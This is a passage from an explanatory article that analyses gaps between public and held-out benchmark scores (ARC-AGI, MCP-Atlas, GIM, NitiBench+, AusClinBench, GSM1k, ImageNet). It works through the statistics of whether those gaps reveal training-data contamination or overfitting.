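| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | 5.6 points | 7% | 0.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | 6.5 points | 64% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | at most 12.1 points | at most 21% | at most 4% |

The ARC-AGI-3 figures are upper limits because games earn partial scores, which vary less than pass-or-fail scores. According to The Decoder, the score for a level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, then squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes fewer than the human gets no bonus.

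The ARC-AGI-1 tolerance is therefore a reasonable allowance for chance, but the ARC-AGI-2 tolerance is much too small. To accept 95% of systems with a true score of 50%, the foundation would have to raise it to almost 13 points or use about 2,100 tasks in each set.

Matching the difficulty of the two sets improves these odds, and the policy's reason for the 3-point figure is that the foundation has done so. Suppose a system would solve half of all tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so that its true score is 50%. In a random draw, one set may get more of the tasks it finds easy. If the foundation gives both sets the same number of each kind, that source of variation disappears. What remains is the system's own inconsistency on each task, which has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 instead of 0.25:

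√(0.09/120 + 0.09/120) = 0.039

The standard error falls from 6.5 points to 3.9, but 44% of such systems still miss the 3-point tolerance. For more consistent systems, which solve half of the tasks 98% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, the standard error would be 1.8 points and about 10% would miss the tolerance. So a 3-point tolerance works only for systems that almost always solve a given task or almost always fail it.

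Averaging several runs would reduce this inconsistency. With four runs on each set, the less consistent system would fall outside the tolerance about 12% of the time instead of 44%. The foundation uses a single run, with a spending limit of $10,000.

All of this assumes that the sets are equally hard for the system under test. Chollet and colleagues were concerned about uneven difficulty for people when they planned ARC-AGI-2. But they choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so two sets equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a particular model.

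Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows how easily a model can exceed the 3-point limit. On its highest reasoning setting, ARC Prize marks about 95% of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks as passed and gives a semi-private score of 90.4%, a gap of about 5 points. On the next setting down, the model passed roughly nine in ten public tasks and scored 88.3% on the semi-private set, a gap of less than 3 points. Partial credit might raise the public figures slightly. The limit does not apply to commercial models, but if it did, on these figures the highest setting would fail and the next would pass. There is little reason to treat the two settings differently, because a 5-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors here, and a gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

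### Tolerances centred on zero

ARC Prize expects public scores to be higher than semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1 and lower on ARC-AGI-3, yet it allows the same size of gap in either direction. Suppose the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are 5 points easier for every system. A sound system scoring near 50% would then have an expected gap of 5 points, half the limit, and about 19% of such systems would fail instead of 7%.

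In the other direction, a system whose semi-private score is 9 points above its public score would pass, although its gap is 14 points from the expected one. This result is more suspicious than an unusually high public score, because the system, or the model it relies on, could have already seen the semi-private tasks, and the foundation publishes the semi-private score.

On ARC-AGI-3 the problem is reversed. A system that scores 14 points higher on the public games passes, although the policy expects lower scores there. The Decoder reports that in a test run with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A submission of this kind that had mastered three of the 25 public games and could play no others would score 12% on the public set and 0% on the semi-private one. Under the rule, these scores would be in good agreement.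 The published score of 0% would be correct, but the small gap would hide that none of the system's skill on the public games carried over to the semi-private ones.

A limit on the gap in percentage points is generally too loose for low scores. In 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored almost twice as high on the public tasks as on the semi-private ones, but both gaps were well within 10 points. The limit is also too loose for scores near 100%. A system that scored 90% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 99% on the semi-private ones would pass, even though the gap is about five standard errors.

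The foundation could fix most of this by measuring the usual gap with systems that have seen neither set. It could then centre the tolerance on that gap and set the width from the number of tasks and the level of the scores. The average gap of 3.6 points in the 2024 table is a rough starting point for ARC-AGI-1, although exposure to the public tasks may have raised it. The tolerance would then run from about −7 to +15 points for scores around 50%, and would be much narrower for scores near 100%.

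### A gap that narrows over time

For commercial models, the foundation tracks how the gap changes from one model to the next. Under its policy, a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking. Suppose exposure to the public tasks adds 8 points to current models' public scores and nothing to their semi-private scores. If semi-private tasks then leak into training data and add 5 points to later models' semi-private scores, the gap falls from 8 points to 3.

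Under the policy, a small gap therefore counts as agreement in a single submission but may be a warning in a series of models. A leak would help a submission meet the tolerance on ARC-AGI-1, because it would bring the lower score closer to the higher one.

The warning also depends on which set is easier. On ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private score should be higher than the public one, so a leak would widen the gap. On ARC-AGI-2, where the expected gap is about zero, a leak would push the semi-private score above the public one. The policy describes only a narrowing gap, which is the right sign of a leak on ARC-AGI-1 but would miss one on the other two versions. Watching for semi-private scores that rise faster than public ones would be safer, whatever the starting gap.

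Even on ARC-AGI-1, the gap can narrow without a leak, because both scores approach 100% as models improve. Claude 3.5 had a gap of 7 points in 2024. Claude Opus 5, on its highest setting, passed 395 of the 400 public tasks (98.75%) and scored 97.5% on the semi-private set, a gap of about 1 point. The difference did not shrink when measured in odds, the number of tasks solved for each one failed. Claude 3.5's odds were 1.6 times as high on the public set as on the semi-private set, and Opus 5's were about twice as high. Opus 5 failed only a handful of tasks, so this apparent increase means little, but the fall from 7 points to 1 is not evidence of a leak either.

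ARC Prize's *Results* shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three semi-private sets in November 2026, which leaves little room for a gap in any version of ARC-AGI. With both public and semi-private scores this high, the foundation can no longer learn much about leakage from the gap. It could learn more by testing models on fresh tasks in the old format, but it instead relies on releasing a new version roughly once a year. New versions reduce the effect of any leak on future scores. They don't show whether a leak inflated the old scores, because the difficulty, and sometimes the whole format, changes at the same time.

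### Keeping the tasks hidden

The private set of ARC-AGI-1 had been in use since 2019, and four competitions had reported scores on the same 100 tasks. Chollet and colleagues estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores. Cioppa and colleagues cite this case as an example of how repeated scoring can slowly leak information about a test set.

The gap tolerance offered no protection here because it compares public scores with semi-private scores, not private ones. Chollet and colleagues instead proposed larger sets, with one for scores during a competition and another for the final result. ARC-AGI-2 follows this plan, with 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the competition and 120 private tasks for the final result.

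In 2024, the best competition score on the private set was 55.5%, close to the best semi-private score of 53.6% on the second leaderboard, where entrants could use about 1,000 times more computing power. ARC Prize took this as a sign that better methods matter more than computing power. However, repeated scoring on the private set could also have raised the competition result a little.

The semi-private tasks face a more direct risk because the foundation sends them to the companies whose models it tests. It requires these companies to agree to zero data retention, meaning they keep no copy of the questions. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 under terms that required data retention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model under those terms. The foundation offered to publish results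 if it could run the tests without handing over the questions.

The refusal was sensible, even if Anthropic never intended to train on the tasks. The foundation could not have checked what happened to stored copies, and a later model trained on them could have scored higher without exceeding the permitted gap. The refusal did delay the testing of a leading model. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so the two organisations presumably found an acceptable arrangement. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use the next model with zero data retention until the company introduced customer-controlled storage.

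### When both scores rise together

The gap can't be used to detect anything that raises both scores by the same amount. If familiarity with ARC puzzles adds 10 points to both a system's public and semi-private scores, the gap doesn't change. Chollet and colleagues argue that such familiarity is raising both scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They call this knowledge overfitting and say they cannot tell whether companies are doing it on purpose.

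This can happen without any hidden task leaking. A model that trains on many public puzzles of the same type becomes good at that type, including puzzles it has never seen. By 2024 researchers had released about 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks, as well as a program that generates unlimited variants of the original training tasks. The team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic data and scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 16.5% for the second-place team.

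The evidence for commercial models comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation presents each grid as rows of numbers, and its prompt doesn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model.

This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, since the numbers alone do not indicate those colours. It is much weaker evidence that familiarity with the puzzles raised the score, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the size of the effect. Rerunning the same tasks with unfamiliar symbols in place of the numbers could help show whether there was one. A large drop in the score would suggest that the model depended on the usual format, although some of the drop might only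 mean that the new symbols were harder to read.

Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it only needs to show that a model can solve new ARC puzzles, then practice on similar puzzles is ordinary learning and the semi-private score is accurate. But ARC Prize claims that its tests measure how well a system adapts to problems nobody prepared it for, and practice on the format is a problem for that claim. Such practice also creates a tradeoff for test designers, because making the public and hidden tasks more alike makes a gap easier to interpret but also makes the public tasks better practice for the hidden ones.

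ARC-AGI-3 was partly meant to address this problem, but it may already have the same one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on it, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. The Decoder compared that rise with results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less. Opus 5 output the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his benchmark cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

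Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. He has an interest in defending ARC-AGI-3, but his first point is fair because a few games on one private benchmark cannot settle the question. Witness can still provide evidence that the foundation's own sets cannot, because its games come from a different designer. Practice on ARC-style games could raise public and semi-private ARC-AGI-3 scores equally, but it should help less on Witness.

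## Public and private scores on MCP-Atlas and GIM

ARC Prize judges each submission's gap on its own. A tester who has gaps for many models can also compare them. This helps to distinguish an easier public set, which raises every model's public score, from exposure to the public questions, which may raise only some models' scores. Two 2026 benchmarks, MCP-Atlas and GIM, each split one pool of questions into public and private sets and compare the two scores for every model they report.

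MCP-Atlas tests how well AI models use tools such as search engines and databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call outside tools. In one task, the model has to find the abstract of a research paper and the details of a company's most successful advertising campaign, which requires searching both an archive of papers and the company's records. A second model then checks the answer against a list of facts, and the first model passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit.

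In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) randomly split 1,000 tasks into public and private halves of 500 each and ran 20 models on all of them. The gap, public score minus private score, ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points and did not depend on how good a model was overall. Only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half.

| Provider | Models | Average gap | Compared with the overall average of 5.9 |
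|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | +8.4 | +2.5 |
| Google | 4 | +5.2 | −0.7 |
| Anthropic | 6 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Open-source | 3 | +3.8 | −2.1 |

The overall average counts each model once. It leaves out Meta's single model, for which Bandi and colleagues give no separate figure.

### An audit trigger of 6 points

Bandi and colleagues mark any gap above 6 points for audit. The average model passed 65% of the tasks, and at that rate the 95% margin for the gap between two sets of 500 is:

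1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/500 + 0.65 × 0.35/500) = 0.059

The trigger is therefore almost the same as the margin of chance for one typical model. If the two halves were equally hard, a model that had not seen the public tasks would exceed the trigger about 2% of the time, and 20 such models would produce half a false flag on average. All six OpenAI models exceeded it, with gaps from 7.0 to 9.6 points.

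Bandi and colleagues decline to attribute these gaps to contamination. They say the gaps could also come from differences between the public and private halves or in how each provider's models are run, and they warn that the provider groups are small and uneven. Their caution is right, mainly because nearly all the models have a gap in the same direction.

### Subtracting the average gap

When models from several companies all do better on the same 500 public tasks, the first explanation to suspect is that those tasks are easier, because that alone would explain every gap. Exposure would explain the gaps only if almost every provider had trained on the public tasks and gained from it.

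A random split would rarely produce a difference this large. If any two models' results on a task have a correlation of 0.5, the average gap of 20 models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a random split would produce an average gap of at least 5.9 points, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. Even if all the models passed and failed exactly the same tasks, this would happen only about 5% of the time. So an easier public half is the simplest explanation, but exposure shared by most providers remains possible.

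A tester should subtract the shared gap before judging any single model, whatever its cause. If models with no unfair advantage on the public set have an expected gap of 5.9 points, a trigger at 6 points flags nearly half of them.

Subtracting the average gap changes which models look unusual. The largest gap, 9.6 points, is less than 4 points above the average. With the same assumed correlation, one model's distance from the average has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a gap that far above the average is unremarkable among 20 models. Kimi K2.5's gap, which doesn't set off the trigger, is 6.7 points below the average, or about three standard errors. Training on the public tasks would have widened its gap, so an odd run or private tasks that happened to suit the model are more likely explanations.

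OpenAI's models stand out more as a group than individually. Their own gaps raise the overall average, so a fairer comparison is with the other 13 models in the table, whose gaps average 4.7 points. OpenAI's average is 3.7 points higher. The standard error of that difference is about 1 point under the same assumption, and somewhat more if OpenAI's models tend to fail the same tasks. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even after allowing for OpenAI being the most extreme of four groups. Bandi and colleagues have every model's result on every task, so they could measure the correlation assumed here.

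The remaining 3.7 points do not prove that OpenAI trained on the public tasks. The public half may contain more tasks of a kind that OpenAI's models handle well. The six models probably share much of their training data and methods, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to six. Subtraction also removes any gain that all the models share from exposure to the public tasks. If every model had gained 5 points this way, the last column of the table would be the same.

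### Release dates and training dates

A model cannot have trained on tasks released after its training ended, so the gap between its public and private scores reflects only chance and how much easier the public half is. Bandi and colleagues give neither the release date of the public half nor the models' training dates, but some version names contain a date. These dates are 29 September 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 November for GPT-5.1 and 11 December for GPT-5.2.

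GPT-5.1's gap is at least 7 points. If the public half came out after 13 November 2025, GPT-5.1 did not train on it, and something else would have to explain OpenAI's large gaps, at least for the older models. If the public half came out much earlier, all six models could have trained on it. The most informative comparison would be between OpenAI models finished before the public half's release and those finished after it, because models from one company are more alike than models from different ones.

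A model could find the published answers during the test, even if its training ended before the public release. The release includes the facts that each answer must contain and a worked solution, and many of the tasks give the model a search engine. The model's search records would show whether it found the answers.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together in GIM

GIM, the Grounded Integration Measure, is a reasoning test from Meta. One question presents a letter dated 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced in 1963, so the right answer is that the letter is probably a forgery. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) released 615 of the 820 questions and kept 205 private. *GIM* reports results for 47 configurations of 22 models, each a model run at a particular setting, such as how long it may reason.

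They do not compare percentages. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. A question is hard if even strong models do badly on it, and a model is strong if it does well on hard questions. Since each estimate depends on the other, a computer adjusts both until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. In GIM the prediction is:

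transformed score = discrimination × (ability − difficulty) + judge's leniency

Discrimination is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The last term corrects for differences in how generously the five AI judges mark. The transformed score is in logits, the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 50% is 0 logits and 73% is 1 logit.

Patel and colleagues then estimate each configuration's ability twice, once from the public questions and once from the private ones. A model gets less credit for an easy question, so an easier public set should not create a gap. The method also treats a failed connection or an empty reply as missing instead of wrong. A few configurations lost around 10% of their answers that way, and counting these as wrong could create a gap if the losses fell unevenly on the two sets.

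The two abilities had a correlation of about 0.97. The median difference between them was 0.13 logits, enough to move a score on a typical question from 50% to 53%. 95% of the differences were below about 0.45 logits, which would move the score from 50% to 61%. The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than these differences, because it would still be 0.97 if every model's public ability were half a logit too high.

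Patel and colleagues conclude that no model has the advantage on the public questions that contamination would produce. None could have had it, because all 820 questions were private when they ran the models. The results therefore do not show that the method can detect contamination. If the companies kept their agreements not to train on the questions, the results do show how large the gap is for uncontaminated models, which is at least as useful.

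Because these results are clean, later comparisons also avoid the weakness of subtracting an average. If the models had already trained on the public questions, the method would have treated those questions as easy and hidden the exposure. The difficulty estimates come from models that had seen none of them, so a later model that has seen them should show extra ability on the public set. Patel and colleagues plan to recalculate the difficulties when they retire a question or revise the set of judges. They should leave newer models out of that calculation, or the new estimates may hide those models' exposure.

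### False flags among 47 honest configurations

In future, Patel and colleagues will review any model whose two abilities differ by more than two standard errors. Chance alone takes an honest model past that limit, in one direction or the other, about 4.6% of the time. For 47 honest configurations the expected number of false flags is:

47 × 0.0455 = 2.1

About half of these flags would be in the suspicious direction, with the public ability higher. The chance of at least one flag would be about 89% if the configurations were independent, but several are the same model at different settings, so flags would tend to cluster.

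Keeping the chance of any false flag among the 47 below 5% would require a limit of about 3.3 standard errors, which would miss many real cases. Two standard errors is a sensible limit when a flag only leads to a review, but a limit that leads to rejection, like ARC Prize's tolerances, needs to be wider.

All this assumes that the standard errors are right, and in GIM they seem to be too small. Patel and colleagues give most abilities a 95% interval of about ±0.05 logits, which implies a standard error of about 0.026 for the full 820 questions. The difference between an ability estimated from 615 questions and one estimated from 205 should have a standard error about 2.3 times as large, or 0.06, so the rule would flag any difference above 0.12 logits. Since the median difference was 0.13, it would have flagged about half of the honest configurations instead of two. In the appendix, Patel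 and colleagues describe the median difference as well below the typical standard error, which is inconsistent with intervals of ±0.05.

A likely reason is that the formula treats five judges' scores for the same answer as independent. The judges mostly agree, so the evidence is closer to one score per answer. The standard error could therefore be up to twice what the formula gives, but even that would not fully explain the spread.

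Patel and colleagues could avoid the problem by basing the limit on the observed differences. A limit of 0.45 logits would have flagged two or three of the 47. However, a model could then gain a moderate amount from the public questions without a review.

### A large gap as proof of exposure

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is a test of Thai law, with questions from real court decisions and marks from 0 to 10 on the scale of the Thai bar examination. Akarajaradwong and colleagues divide its 1,670 questions into a hidden test set of 500, a public set of 498 and a reserve of 672, which will replace the hidden set if the hidden set leaks. They drew the public and hidden sets by the same procedure, with almost equal numbers from each of 17 areas of law.

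Thirteen models answered the whole test in three ways: from memory, with a search tool, and with the relevant law provided. Their public and hidden scores differed by 0.05 points on average and never by more than 0.16. Akarajaradwong and colleagues infer that a new model whose public score is "far ahead" of its hidden score was exposed to the public set, but they give no threshold for "far ahead".

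A limit of 0.16 points, the largest gap among the first 13 models, would be too low. If a fourteenth model that has not trained on the public set is much like those 13, it has a one in 14 chance of having the largest gap. The leaderboard has 20 other models, so one or two would probably exceed the limit even if none had trained on the public set. If one new model in 20 has trained on it and every such model exceeds the limit, fewer than half of the models above the limit will have trained on the public set.

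A gap of a full point would be far more convincing, since it is six times the largest gap among the 13 models. Even then, the comparison is less reliable for models at the top of the leaderboard. All 13 models are open-weight (anyone can download them), and the best of them scored about 4.9 with the search tool, while the leading model scored 7.78. Strong models can answer harder questions, and nobody has measured whether the two sets contain equally many hard questions that only such models get right.

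A very large gap would therefore show that the model has some advantage on the public questions, but not that it trained on them. Its developers may have used the public set to choose a prompt or a version of the model, which is a normal use of it. The model may also have trained on the original court decisions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues copied the reference answers from those decisions, so training data that happened to include more cases from the public set than from the held-out set would produce a gap even if it contained none of the benchmark's files.

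Testers can use the reserve to check a model with suspicious scores. If the model scores well on the public set but equally poorly on the hidden set and a sample of the reserve, its advantage is specific to the public questions. Checking a model this way costs up to $1.74 a question with the search tool, and running the most expensive model on the public set costs about $860.

### Harder public questions and an interval rule in AusClinBench

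*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. The benchmark has 142 questions on Australian medical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and how doctors may bill, and 30 of them are public. The 28 models tested scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public questions, and only seven scored higher on them.

Epstein gives an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points for this difference, but it reflects only the choice of models. Based on that interval, other models would probably also find these 30 questions harder, but the gap could differ with another 30 questions. If the average score varies by about 30 points from question to question, the choice of questions alone gives the gap a standard error of about 6 points. Epstein also found that the answer key for one public question, on rheumatic fever, followed an outdated guideline. Correcting that one answer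 raised the number of models with the right answer from 8 to 18 and the average public score by about 1.2 points.

The mix of subjects explains little of the difference. Weighting each subject's average score by its share of the public and hidden questions predicts a gap of less than 1 point. The public questions are probably harder within each subject, which could hide the effect of exposure on scores.

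The held-out questions may also lose their value, because Epstein sent all 142 questions to three Anthropic models through an ordinary subscription, which offered no protection against data collection. To make later contamination detectable, Epstein suggests publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the held-out set and giving the public questions a canary string, a unique piece of text that would reveal their presence in training data.

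AusClinBench also has an unusual pass rule. It compares the whole 95% interval of the leading model's score with the mark. If the interval is entirely above the mark, the model passes. If it is entirely below, the model fails, and if it crosses the mark, the tester needs more questions. The original plan set the mark at 90%. Five questions have no settled answer and do not count towards the score, so 137 remain:

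| Correct answers out of 137 | Position of the interval | Result at a 90% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 116 or fewer | Entirely below 90% | Fail |
| 117 to 130 | Crosses 90% | More questions needed |
| 131 or more | Entirely above 90% | Pass |

The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 right, or 92.7%. Its interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result was undecided. It would have passed a simple mark of 90%.

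The rule works like the guard band in Ahamie's hidden mark, except that its width depends on the number of questions. A model needs 95.6% to pass a test of 137 questions, and a small test may have too few questions for any model to pass. A perfect score on the 30 public questions would leave the result undecided, because the interval would start at 88.6%. This is an advantage over a fixed mark, which passes or fails a model however few questions there are.

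In September, after seeing the results of an earlier version, Epstein raised the mark to 95%, arguing that one error in ten is too many for a rule that decides a subsidy or a vaccine. The higher mark made it harder to pass and easier to fail, and Epstein discloses that a fail would have led to further work on the project. The result is undecided at either mark, so the change did not affect the verdict here, but a tester who can move the mark after seeing the scores can often choose the verdict.

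Epstein acknowledges two other weaknesses in the rule. The leading model is the best of 28, so its score probably includes some luck. And a tester who keeps adding questions until the interval clears the mark will eventually pass or fail some models by chance. Setting a maximum number of questions in advance would limit the second problem.

The rule also combines the public and held-out questions in one score, so a model that had memorised the public answers would gain up to 30 correct answers. Using only the 107 held-out questions would remove that advantage with little drawback, since a model would need 103 correct answers (96.3%) to pass at the 90% mark.

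## New questions for old tests in GSM1k and ImageNet

MCP-Atlas and GIM have had private questions from the start. Many older tests have none, because their makers published every question. A researcher who doubts the scores on such a test can write new questions in the same style, keep them private and run the same models on both sets. The new questions then serve as the held-out set, although they may be easier or harder than the originals.

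In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a well-known set of arithmetic problems. Some models scored several points lower on the new version, and others scored no lower. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and every model's score fell by about the same amount.

### Matching the difficulty of GSM8K

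GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that the problems had leaked into training data. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a private counterpart that people wrote entirely themselves.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. The team asked for short and long problems in the same proportions as in GSM8K. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. This check and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. Large numbers are harder for models, so the team removed another 170 problems to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

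People could hardly tell the two sets apart. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k therefore seems no harder for people, though 14 is a small sample. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models whose training data predated GSM8K. This is weak evidence, at least for GPT-2, which solved less than 1% of either set and would have scored about the same on a much harder set.

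### Which models dropped

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.2% | 79.3% | −0.1 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
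| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Of the 63 models in the full results, 52 did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, and the average drop was about 2 points. The standard error of a single drop was between 1 and 2 points for most models, so many of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

Comparing model families is more informative. All six of Microsoft's Phi models dropped by 1.1 to 6.3 points on GSM1k, and nine of Mistral's ten models also dropped. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly dropped, and several did better on GSM1k. Harder questions would not easily explain this difference, because Gemini Pro and Phi-3 Mini had almost the same score on GSM8K and a harder test should have lowered both.

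Zhang and colleagues reported larger drops in the first version of the paper, up to 13 points, with almost 10 for Phi-3. In the later version, the largest drop is 8 points, and the four Phi-3 models lose between 1 and 4.4. Between the two versions, the team raised the limit on answer length because some models reached the old limit before they finished reasoning. That may explain part of the change, but only if the old limit had cut off more answers on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

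A drop near zero does not show that a model's training data was clean. Memorised answers help only with questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so a model that can solve 93% of the problems unaided can gain at most 7 points. Zhang and colleagues are also inclined to think that strong models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned only that model's training data.

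### Drops and signs of memorisation

To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability, per character, that each model assigns to the exact text of the GSM8K problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a correlation of 0.36.

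The paper calls this figure r² in one place and a rank correlation in another. A rank correlation fits the other statistics better. If that is right, the link is fairly weak, and differences in memorisation would account for only about 13% of the variation in how the models rank by score drop.

The uneven drops are good evidence of fitting to GSM8K, but weaker evidence of contamination in particular. Math-Shepherd, for example, had one of the largest drops but assigned a fairly low probability to the GSM8K text. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues think this may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability and hardly dropped, although their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also produce a drop without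 contamination, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K.

### A new test set for ImageNet

ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and an image classifier has to name each photograph's category. By 2019 researchers had compared classifiers on the same test photographs for almost ten years and had often chosen settings based on the results, which raised the worry of adaptive overfitting.

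Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. Every classifier scored roughly 10 to 14 points lower on the 10,000 new photographs, whereas chance would account for a drop of about one point.

The ranking barely changed. The best classifier on the old photographs fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues summarised the results with a straight line:

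new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A classifier that was 10 points better on the old photographs was thus about 11 points better on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting should have shrunk the advantage of later classifiers, because they came after more years of tuning on the old photographs. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that the team also rebuilt, 10 extra points on the old images went with about 17 on the new ones.

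If the new photographs were simply harder, better classifiers would be expected to lose fewer points. Recht and colleagues describe this with a model in which each classifier has a skill and each photograph a difficulty. When difficulty varies equally in both sets, the model reduces to:

new score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old score) − d)

Here Φ is the bell curve's running total, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹ reverses it, and d is the added difficulty. With d = 0.35, the formula predicts the new scores of all eight ImageNet classifiers in the paper's main table to within 1.5 points, so one change in the photographs is enough to explain nearly the whole pattern. The formula gives 72.6% for the best classifier and 42.6% for AlexNet.

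The way workers selected the photographs had a large effect. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers chose each photograph for its category and built three test sets from the same pool:

| Selection of photographs | Average share of workers choosing them | Average change from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Shares matched to the old photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any photograph chosen by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
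| Those chosen most often in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but the average score differed by about 14 points between them. Testing on only the third set would have shown no drop.

This explanation is incomplete, because the old photographs had an average share of 71% in the same exercise, so the matched set should have been about as easy. One possible reason is that only about ten workers judged each new photograph. Some unclear photographs would have reached a high share by luck, making the set harder than its average suggests. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out that adaptive overfitting raised every classifier's old score by the same amount.

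### Even and uneven drops

The two studies suggest that contamination is likely if the drops are uneven and the models with the largest drops also show signs of memorisation. They also suggest that the new test is probably harder if every model's score drops and the ranking holds. The comparison with an average gap on MCP-Atlas doesn't use the ranking or signs of memorisation.

Four hypothetical models score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on an old test. The table shows what they might score on a rebuilt test in three situations. In the first, the rebuilt test is harder by the same d of 0.35. In the other two, it is exactly as hard as the old one.

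| Model | Old test | New test harder | B and D had memorised old answers | All had memorised a third of the old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| B | 80% | 69% | 69% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 57% | 71% | 55% |
| D | 60% | 46% | 48% | 40% |

Model B loses 10 or 11 points in every situation, so its gap alone can't show which one applies. The first two situations can be told apart by the other models' scores. If the new test is harder, all four models drop and keep their order. If only B and D had memorised answers, A's and C's scores don't change, and C overtakes B.

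The rule fails in the third situation. If a model has memorised a share s of the old answers, its old score is:

old score = s + (1 − s) × true score

If s is one third for every model, all four models' scores drop, the ranking stays the same and the better models lose less. A harder test produces the same pattern, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A clean reference, such as people's results on both sets or those of a model that certainly never saw the old questions, might distinguish them. Signs of memorisation in every model would also help.

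*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) argues that the third situation is the usual one. Xiao and Cheng compared how 47 models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, answered original and reworded questions from four tests. The models' rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination is mostly uniform, but their figures fit low contamination at least as well. After subtracting the effect of rewording on a clean model, they found a median advantage of zero on the original wording. If all the models had memorised that wording, most of them should still have shown an advantage.

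The subtraction was necessary because rewording HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 points. Without clean models for comparison, the added difficulty would have looked like severe contamination.

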